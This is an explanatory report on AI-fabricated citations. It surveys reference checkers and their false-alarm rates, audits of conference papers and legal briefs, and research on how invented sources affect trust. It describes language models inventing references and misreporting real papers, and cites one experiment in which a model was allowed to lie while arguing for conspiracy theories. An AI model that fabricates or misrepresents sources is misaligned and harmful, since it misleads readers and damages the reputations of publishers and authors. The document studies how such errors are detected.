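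Most checkers therefore rely on titles, and they have to allow for small differences in wording. Sakai and colleagues used a common measure:

similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits ÷ length of the longer title)

In one study, a cited title was treated as suspicious if its similarity to the real title was below 0.9. One reference in the data gave the title "A systematic evaluation of large language models for natural", leaving out the final words, "language generation tasks". The full title has 86 characters and 26 were missing, so the similarity is 1 − 26/86, or 0.70, and the software would flag a real paper. It can also make the opposite error. If a model changed "generation" to "translation" in the full title, that would take five edits and score 0.94, so a check of the title alone would accept a paper that may not exist.

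Many real works are also missing from the databases. An older book or a government report may have no record in any of them, and a paper in another language may be listed only under its original title. CiteTracer has a separate "potential" class for references that it can neither confirm nor reject, such as those that cite blog posts or give an author's name as Kate when the record has Katherine. General chatbots made little use of this class. When Li and colleagues offered it to GPT-5.5, the model still labelled 152 of 245 such references as hallucinated.

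Searching the web fills some gaps in coverage, but it can also return results for invented papers. Sakai and colleagues describe a conference paper that cited "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly from the proceedings of a 2024 conference. The proceedings contain no such paper, yet Google Scholar had an entry for it.

In a pilot reported in *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs* (Misra and Udandarao, 2026), exact lookup detected about 65% of invented references. A search that allowed for differences in wording raised this to about 75% but also produced some false alarms. These figures are approximate because only around thirty of the roughly 200 references tested were invented.

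### Scans of conference papers

GPTZero, the company that examined KPMG's report, has also scanned papers from two large machine-learning conferences. Esau, Shmatko and colleagues report in *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions* that 50 of 300 submissions contained at least one false citation. Three to five reviewers had already read each submission, and most had missed the problem. Two of the 50 had an average rating of 8 out of 10, which would almost certainly have got them accepted.

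GPTZero then worked with the organisers to scan all of the roughly 20,000 submissions, according to BetaKit's *Startup investigation reveals 50 peer-reviewed papers contained AI-hallucinated citations*. Li and colleagues later collected 647 submissions that the organisers had rejected for fabricated references, or 3.3% of the 19,525 valid submissions, compared with 17% in GPTZero's first sample of 300. That sample may not have been typical, or the organisers may have applied a stricter standard. Some authors had also withdrawn their papers.

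In *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process*, ICLR says that its checking system had "a significant false positive rate". For instance, it flagged real references when authors had translated a foreign title into English. At least three people therefore reviewed every paper with a flagged reference, and authors could appeal. The organisers told Nature that the system flagged about 1,000 submissions. If so, about a third of those were not rejected for fabricated references, though some of them may have been withdrawn.

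Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 for *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. They list 100 false citations and give the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another, about 1% either way. Some of the citations were obvious fakes, including one credited to "John Doe and Jane Smith" and two to "Firstname Lastname and Others". Others cited real papers with wrong details, such as listed authors who had nothing to do with the paper. The team behind one affected paper replied with the reference they had meant to give, a real 2021 paper with the same first author and a different title.

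GPTZero used the scan to promote the checker it sells, as The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* points out. The company says a human expert verified each of the 100 listed examples, so its commercial interest is not much reason to doubt them. But the company does not say how many real references the software also flagged, and its commercial interest is a better reason to be cautious about that omission.

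Sakai and colleagues, who are not selling a product, do give that kind of figure. Naddaf and Quill cited their count of affected papers at three computational linguistics conferences. They extracted 741,656 references from 17,842 papers, and their software flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. Checking by hand, they confirmed an invented reference in only 295 of these flagged papers, or one in ten. The true total is probably higher, because they gave authors the benefit of the doubt and the software looked only for certain kinds of reference.

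Several flagged references in one paper are much stronger evidence of invention than a single one. Of the papers with one flagged reference, 5% had an invented one, compared with 61% of those with four flags and all ten of those with nine or more. Parsing errors and gaps in databases can also cause flags, but they seldom affect many references in the same paper. Sakai and colleagues recommend checking any paper with three or four flags more closely. They oppose automatic penalties, partly because an author may have copied a false entry from a database without using AI.

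### CiteAudit and the commercial checkers

For *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a checker and two sets of references to test it on. The checker divides the work among five AI agents. The first extracts the references, and the second looks for each one among works the system has already verified. If the reference is new, the third searches the web and the fourth compares the results with the reference. If they don't match, the fifth searches Google Scholar and publishers' sites, and the comparison runs again. Stopping early saves time and money, and the system takes about 11 seconds to check ten references.

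The researchers made one test set by altering real references. The other came from actual manuscripts and contained 467 false references and 2,889 real ones. In both sets "false" includes corrupted citations. These are the results on the references from manuscripts:

| Checker | False references caught | Real references wrongly flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 444 (95%) | 149 (5%) | 75% |
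| Gemini 3 Pro | 351 (75%) | 412 (14%) | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 349 (75%) | 756 (26%) | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 366 (78%) | 1,379 (48%) | 21% |
| GPTZero | 338 (72%) | 1,358 (47%) | 20% |

CiteAudit's accuracy here is 94.9%. The first version of the paper reported better results, with an overall accuracy of 97.2% according to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*. The revised figure for the two sets combined is 96.0%. Accuracy is a poor guide in any case, because 86% of the references from manuscripts were real, so a checker that never flagged anything would score 86% on them.

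GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 48% of the real references from manuscripts but none of the 3,586 real references in the other set. The second set came from clean database entries, while manuscript references have inconsistent formatting and missing details. Shi and colleagues also noticed that commercial models did not reliably search when told to. Neither explanation fully accounts for the difference, and a user could not predict which result to expect.

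GPTZero says that its checker catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations, but admits that its false-alarm rate is higher because it flags anything it can't find online. Li and colleagues found that it caught 67% of flawed citations and wrongly flagged 37% of valid ones. Both research teams compared GPTZero with their own checkers on their own test sets. They also counted small errors in a single field as flaws, whereas GPTZero says it ignores mistakes that a human would plausibly make. These differences could explain many of the misses, but not why GPTZero flagged so many valid references.

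CiteTracer did much better in the test that Li and colleagues designed. It caught 99.8% of the false references. It wrongly labelled 3.3% of the valid ones as hallucinated when it had clean data, and 6.8% when it had to read a PDF. Of 807 references that ICLR had rejected as fabricated, it labelled 796 as hallucinated and 11 as doubtful. That set contained no real references, so the result doesn't measure false alarms.

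### Why a flag alone proves little

A made-up example shows how much false alarms matter. Suppose an editor runs a checker on 10,000 references, with these assumptions:

- 27 references are fabricated, which is the rate Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central in August 2025.
- The checker catches 95% of fabricated references.
- It wrongly flags 3% of real ones.

The checker flags about 26 fabricated references (0.95 × 27) and 299 real ones (0.03 × 9,973), so only 8% of its 325 flags are correct. The table shows what happens if one assumption changes.

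| Fabricated references in 10,000 | Real references wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 3% | 26 | 299 | 8% |
| 27 | 0.3% | 26 | 30 | 46% |
| 191 (Zhao's estimate for SSRN) | 3% | 181 | 294 | 38% |

Even if a checker raised a tenth as many false alarms, most of its flags on the first collection would be wrong. The 8% is close to the rate in practice, since Sakai and colleagues found an invented reference in one of every ten flagged papers.

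The checker is still useful because the editor has to look up 325 references instead of 10,000, and only one or two fabricated works remain among the other 9,675. The danger is treating a flag as proof that a work is fabricated. If each real reference has an independent 3% chance of a false alarm, an honest paper with 40 real references has a 70% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.97⁴⁰). Because arXiv may ban an author for a year, someone has to confirm that the flagged work doesn't exist before anyone accuses the author.

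Publishers still rely on people for that step. Frontiers, a Swiss publisher, runs its own AI tool on new manuscripts. Elena Vicario, its head of research integrity, says the tool flags possible reference problems in around 5% of manuscripts, but not all of the flagged references are AI inventions. The figure also covers irrelevant and retracted works, so it is not a rate of fabrication. Alison Johnston, the politics editor who rejected a quarter of her January submissions, checks references with the plagiarism software iThenticate. A real reference has normally appeared in other papers' reference lists, so the software should find a match for it. She looks up by hand any references that match only partly or in odd ways.

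### Checking legal citations

A case citation names an exact place in print, which should make it easier to check than a reference to a paper. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested how well AI agents check case citations. Their benchmark, LePhantomCite, contains 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022, when AI was unlikely to have written them. The researchers inserted errors into half of the excerpts. These included citations that led nowhere, real citations paired with the wrong case name, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and false accounts of what the court decided. They also added 300 statements that language models had written about court decisions in an earlier study.

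The agents could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions.

| Checker | Share of errors caught | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 58% | 37% |
| GPT-5 as an agent | 84% | 41% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 63% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as an agent | 67% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as an agent | 41% | 12% |

Searching helped GPT-5 catch far more errors, but more than half of its flags were still wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors. The two cheap models would be little use to a court because at least five of every six of their flags were wrong. About a quarter of all citations in the benchmark contained an error. Ordinary briefs contain far fewer errors, so an even smaller share of flags would be right. Some apparent false alarms were real mistakes by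 the lawyers who wrote the briefs. Claude Code found more than ten of these, including a citation to volume 216 of a reporter that should have been to volume 276.

Paywalls limit what even a good agent can do. CourtListener's lookup found nothing for 132 correct citations in the test. Gemini wrongly flagged 66% of these, while GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25%, mostly because it looked elsewhere before giving a verdict. Commercial databases have more court opinions and much of the page numbering, but can charge up to $100 for a search. A fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, and GPT-5 caught only 53% of wrong page references.

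Long briefs are another problem. GPT-5 averaged 15 steps on excerpts that typically contained two citations, and it reached the 30-step limit on almost a third of them. The longest brief in the collection has more than 1,000 citations. Florida now requires lawyers to verify every authority, so even those who use a checker such as Damien Charlotin's PelAIkan still have to look up whatever it flags or can't find.

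People who rely on free chatbots most need tools that check citations. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had been the default in free ChatGPT. The share of case citations that were invented or had the wrong case name fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.2% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, so the result may not hold for newer free models. The later models also cited more cases per document and less famous ones, which take longer to verify.

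In the United States, an unrepresented person may be unable to check such a case without paying. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, and one tribunal there has remarked that a simple search of it is enough to show whether a case exists. But Liu and colleagues note that CanLII doesn't allow automated agents to search it, so a free checker can't use it.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

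A citation to a real source that doesn't support the claim passes all of these existence checks. Khajavi and colleagues state that their checker does not test whether a paper supports the claim. To test that, software must get the full text, find the relevant passage and judge whether it means what the citing author says it means. Paywalls are a bigger obstacle here than in an existence check, which needs only a catalogue record.

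In the legal benchmark, GPT-5 caught 95% of altered quotations and 83% of false accounts of a decision. Finding an altered quotation mostly requires comparing words. The 83% is less impressive than it looks because 258 of the 300 statements that came from language models were wrong, so a checker that flagged all of them would catch every error and be right 86% of the time. Some of the weaker models caught only about half of the errors in content. Liu and colleagues conclude that misrepresented decisions, the type of error most likely to affect the outcome of a case, are also the hardest to detect. Fan and colleagues' grading model was also less reliable at judging whether a source supported a claim than at judging whether the reference was correct.

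A source can fail to support a claim without contradicting it, so a checker that looked only for contradictions would miss some unsupported claims. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), a benchmark of 3,396 claims about court decisions, puts such claims in a separate category. The decisions support a quarter of the claims and contradict half. The rest add something that the decision never mentions, such as the name of the trial judge, the length of a sentence or an earlier case that the court did not cite.

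## Why an invented source may damage trust differently from an ordinary error

People who deal with invented sources often treat them as worse than a model's other mistakes. Chris Moran, who wrote about the Guardian's case in 2023, called "the invention of sources" "particularly troubling" for trusted news organisations, as Futurism reported. Yet a wrong date or a misreported study can mislead readers too. Five claims might explain why an invented source does a different kind of damage:

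1. Readers believe a statement because of a publisher's reputation, which the publisher never lent to it.
2. Readers use citations to check statements, so a false citation defeats the check.
3. A model invents a source in seconds, but showing that the source doesn't exist can take hours.
4. Some of the harm falls on a publisher or author who said nothing.
5. Real gaps in the record start to look suspicious, and real sources become easier to dismiss.

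Experiments and surveys give some evidence on reputation, checking and blame. The evidence on wasted time and wider doubt comes mostly from individual cases.

### A reputation the publisher did not lend

People believe a claim more readily when they trust its source. In an experiment described in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, hearing a claim from a reliable source raised people's belief in it by about 1.3 standard deviations, while hearing the same claim from an unreliable source lowered their belief.

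News brands seem to make people trust AI answers that cite them. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Northwestern University study in which people scanned an answer's citations for outlets such as the New York Times or CNN, often without clicking on them. Some participants called this "a transitive property", meaning that if they trusted CNN, they could trust an AI answer that cited it. Someone who reads only the outlet's name can't tell a real CNN article from an invented one, so they would probably trust an answer citing either one equally.

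*New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in Britain. Trust in an AI answer was above 90% among people who completely trusted the source it cited, about 25% among those who were neutral about the source, and about 10% among those who completely distrusted it. The research was commissioned by a publishers' trade body, which would like AI companies to value its members' names. The survey relies on self-reported habits, so the true effect of a brand may be smaller.

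A newspaper's name is one of several cues that can make a false statement believable. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, showed political news to 1,000 people and found that credibility scores from an AI swayed them more than likes and shares did. In *Label Over Logic* (2026), people trusted a commenter more when the commenter was labeled as human rather than as an AI.

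### Citations that readers don't check

Han, Manoharan and colleagues write in *When Citations Lead Nowhere* that "every reference in a research paper is a promise" because it tells readers where they can check a claim. Two experiments in spring 2024 tested whether a citation raises trust even when it leads to nothing useful.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to relevant web pages, while others got pages chosen at random from earlier participants' questions. Trust averaged 7.73 with no citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, but the difference between one and five was not statistically significant.

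The researchers conclude that citations raised trust even when they were random. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, they found that a citation raised trust by 0.39 points. The increase was 0.27 points smaller when the citation was random, which leaves a gain of about 0.13. They don't report a separate test of whether that remaining gain could be due to chance.

The 0.27-point loss is also hard to explain. Participants saw only a bracketed number unless they moved the mouse over it to reveal the web address, and they did this for just 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. Anyone who didn't look could not have known that a citation was random. Part of the difference probably arose because some groups happened to contain more trusting people than others. The analysis treats ten ratings from one person as if ten people had given them, which makes such chance differences look more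 reliable than they are.

People who checked citations gave lower ratings. Answers with random citations that someone had checked averaged 7.55, about the same as answers with no citation. This might mean that checking removes undeserved trust. But the researchers did not assign anyone to check, so people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to do so.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 4,927 Americans read Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. References raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale and made people slightly more willing to share the answers. When the researchers replaced one link in an answer with a broken or irrelevant one, trust fell by 0.02 points, which could be due to chance. They found no sign that participants noticed the bad links, even on the first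 question, where people spent the most time.

The margin of error is wide enough to include a drop of about 0.05 points, half the gain from having references. The experiment also left the other links in each answer unchanged. It is therefore good evidence that people overlook one bad link among several, but it didn't test how they would treat an answer whose sources were all invented.

Neither experiment used an invented article credited to a real newspaper or journal, and no 2026 experiment seems to have either. The closest recent work shows that people rarely check references. In a user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT's users engaged with references more than other chatbots' users did, but hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. Satisfaction stayed high even for Qwen, whose references were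 less accurate. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), people given pairs of answers based on retrieved sources did not always trust the better one.

Experts often don't check references either. In the *GhostCite* survey, 39 of 94 authors said they pasted formatted references into their papers without checking them, and 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. The samples are small, but the results fit the audits in which most invented references survived peer review.

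An invented citation falsely reassures the many readers who don't look it up. Checking usually works for those who do, because finding nothing is a warning. It fails only when a real source might not turn up either, as with an uncatalogued letter or a news article that an editor might have deleted.

An invented title alone can also mislead readers. Journalists in the EBU study asked ChatGPT whether Turkey is in the EU, and it linked to a nonexistent Wikipedia article on "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". Ponsford (2025), in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*, quotes the study's observation that the EU has no official policy of that name. A reader who didn't click the link could conclude that such a policy exists.

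### The time it takes to disprove a source

Some kinds of invented sources take longer to expose than others. Looking up a court citation or a journal article is usually quick, but the Guardian had to search its own records, and an archivist may have to open a box of letters.

No study seems to have timed this work across different kinds of source. The best figures come from lawyers' bills submitted to courts, but the hours billed presumably include arguing about the fake authority as well as looking for it.

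Ordinary falsehoods also take longer to refute than to write, so this imbalance is not unique to invented sources. To show that a real paper doesn't support a claim, someone has to get the paper and read it, which usually takes longer than finding out that a paper doesn't exist. The imbalance is worst for archives and news publishers, which may have to search their own records to confirm that something never existed.

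### Who gets the blame

In 2025 the BBC published a survey of 2,000 people in Britain about errors in AI-generated news. Ponsford reports that 36% said AI companies should ensure that answers are accurate, and 31% said the government or regulators should set and enforce rules. Another 23% said news providers should be responsible for content associated with their name, even when an AI summary caused the error. When asked directly, 35% instinctively agreed that the news source should be held responsible.

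According to ASIS International, people in every age group held the cited source at least partly responsible. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences* found a similar attitude to AI in the media more generally. In that survey, 63% of British adults looked to government and independent regulators to govern it, but people still held media brands directly responsible.

According to Ponsford, the BBC concludes that these errors can reduce people's trust in both the AI tool and the outlet it names. The survey figures are good evidence that some people would blame the outlet, but they record opinions about responsibility, not how far anyone's trust fell. The survey asked about errors in AI news generally, not about invented articles.

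A reader who learns that a cited article was invented has a reason not to blame the newspaper. The publisher is worse off when a reader finds out that a statement is false but never looks for the article, because that reader will think the newspaper got it wrong. In the survey that Reeves describes, 37% of people did not know that AI tools can make up information or sources, so they would have little reason to suspect the chatbot.

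MediaPost described the Guardian's name and goodwill as "hijacked". A model can do something similar with real material. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini cited a satirical segment on Radio France as its source and linked to a video from The Telegraph. But when a chatbot misreports a real article, the publisher can show readers the text, whereas it can only say that it has found nothing if the article never existed.

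Some harm to third parties doesn't depend on trust. Archive staff lose time to each false catalogue number, whether or not the researcher still trusts the archive. Jonathan Turley had to deny an accusation that came with a fake Washington Post article. The accusation would have hurt him without a source too, but the citation gave it a date and a respected publisher.

### Doubt about real sources

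Moran worried that readers who couldn't find an article would suspect a cover-up. Librarians have reported patrons who trust a chatbot over them, and Judge Castel warned that litigants might pretend to doubt real rulings. Jean Philip De Tender of the EBU predicted more broadly that people who don't know what to trust will end up trusting nothing. None of them gave figures for how often any of this happens.

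In an experiment, Ding and colleagues expected people who checked a random citation to trust the chatbot less on later questions, but found no significant drop. The participants rated a chatbot over a few minutes with nothing at stake, so the result is weak evidence about how readers would feel about a newspaper or a court after months of invented citations.

Peer reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) said they usually trusted citations unless something looked wrong. One said that after finding a mistake, "my perception of the papers will change". Several had recently begun to pay more attention because AI-generated references were becoming common. But 24 of the 30 reviewers in *GhostCite*'s survey said they had never suspected a fake reference in a submission, so this suspicion may not yet be widespread.

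More suspicion would do some good, since most invented references get through because nobody checks them. But it would do harm if people rejected real sources without checking. Reference checkers already flag many real sources by mistake, and a reader in a hurry might take a flag as proof that the source was invented.

### The case against treating invented sources as special

Invented references are older than chatbots. Elsevier, a large academic publisher, once put a made-up reference in its guide for authors to show the format it wanted. The example was "The art of writing a scientific article", by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, dated 2000. Authors should have replaced it with real references, but *The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing, 2017) reported that nearly 400 papers cited it.

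Pieter Kroonenberg, a retired Dutch statistician, noticed the reference because the first author's name resembled that of a former colleague, John van de Geer. According to ScienceAlert, he was puzzled that an experimental psychologist would write a guide to scientific writing. The surname was also slightly wrong, and the *Journal of Science Communications* did not exist. A journal with almost the same name first appeared in 2002. Similar clues reveal references that a chatbot has invented.

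Harzing (2019), in *The phantom reference strikes again*, blamed citations of a fake reference on careless writing, poor quality control and possibly a software bug. By then it had been cited more than 500 times, even though newspapers in three countries had covered the story. AI played no part in these citations, yet authors, reviewers and editors let them through, which suggests that the underlying fault is a failure to check.

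The comparison is limited because everyone who cited the template cited the same fake, so one warning could expose every copy, while language models rarely invent the same reference twice, so a warning about one exposes few others. The template also named a nonexistent journal and a general guide to writing, so it didn't rely on a real journal's reputation and gave readers little reason to believe any particular finding.

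A stronger objection is that real sources, when authors or chatbots misuse them, mislead more people than invented ones do. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reports that one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacks support in the source cited for it. Hosseini considers misrepresented sources a bigger problem in research than invented ones. Harzing (2025), in *How click-bait was transformed into “fact” through poor academic referencing practices*, traces how careless citing led academics to accept a myth.

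These errors are harder to catch because the source is real. In April 2026 the researcher Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a paper he had co-written, and the summary included a finding that poetry improves memory by 27%. The paper describes poetry workshops about environmental change with two community groups, and it doesn't mention memory or contain that figure. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026), he writes that he noticed only because the paper was his. Someone else could have looked up the title, found it in a real journal and felt reassured.

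In Fan and colleagues' test, models with web search made far more unsupported claims than reference errors. A reader who checked only whether the references were correct would still accept most of the unsupported claims.

Software can also prevent invented references more easily than real references that don't support the claim. Tay describes a system that gives the model retrieved documents, each with a unique code. The model puts a document's code after any sentence that draws on it, and never writes the reference itself. Ordinary software then confirms that each code belongs to a retrieved document and replaces it with the stored reference. This almost eliminates invented references, but the model can still put a document's code after a sentence that misreports it.

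Some invented citations are attached to true claims. In the White House report on children's health, the real source that replaced an invented study of teenagers gave nearly the same figure for anxiety. A reader who believed the original sentence was not badly misled, though anyone who looked for the study wasted their time. Resnik and Hosseini would likewise judge a false reference by whether the findings depend on it.

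A fabricated citation might make AI systems more likely to give false answers, even when it is attached to a true claim. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) tested seven models and found that adding a fabricated citation to a true claim raised the share of answers with false content by 3 to 22 percentage points. Real citations also raised it for six of the seven models, by up to 16 points. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from the presence of any citation. The study tested only AI models, so it provides no evidence about human trust.

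AI can change people's beliefs with false arguments whether or not it invents a source. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a model. They told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The model could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and people who heard the case for it reported more trust in AI than those who heard the case against it.

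Later corrections reversed the increase in belief, an encouraging sign that ordinary falsehoods can be corrected. To test whether invented sources have a different effect, researchers could show people the same false statement with no source, with a real article that doesn't support it, or with an invented article credited to a newspaper they trust. They could then correct the error and measure how much people still believed the statement and trusted the newspaper.

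### Which of the five claims hold up

The strongest argument that invented sources damage trust differently from ordinary errors is that they borrow a real publisher's reputation. Several studies show that people trust statements more when they come with a citation or a respected name, and few readers check the source. But a chatbot that misreports a real Guardian article also borrows the newspaper's reputation, so this harm is not unique to invented sources.

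A false citation defeats checking only when readers take a citation as a sign that someone has already checked the claim, or when it is hard to show that the cited source doesn't exist. For most published works, an invented source is easier to expose than a real one that doesn't support the claim. Claims about how long it takes to disprove a source should also be limited, because the evidence consists of individual cases.

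Harm to third parties is well documented, but the evidence that publishers lose readers' trust is limited to surveys about blame. Unlike a misquoted publisher, one credited with an invented article has no article to show readers. The claim that invented sources cause wider doubt rests almost entirely on argument. If true, it would matter most, because the doubt would also affect publishers and courts whose names no chatbot had misused.
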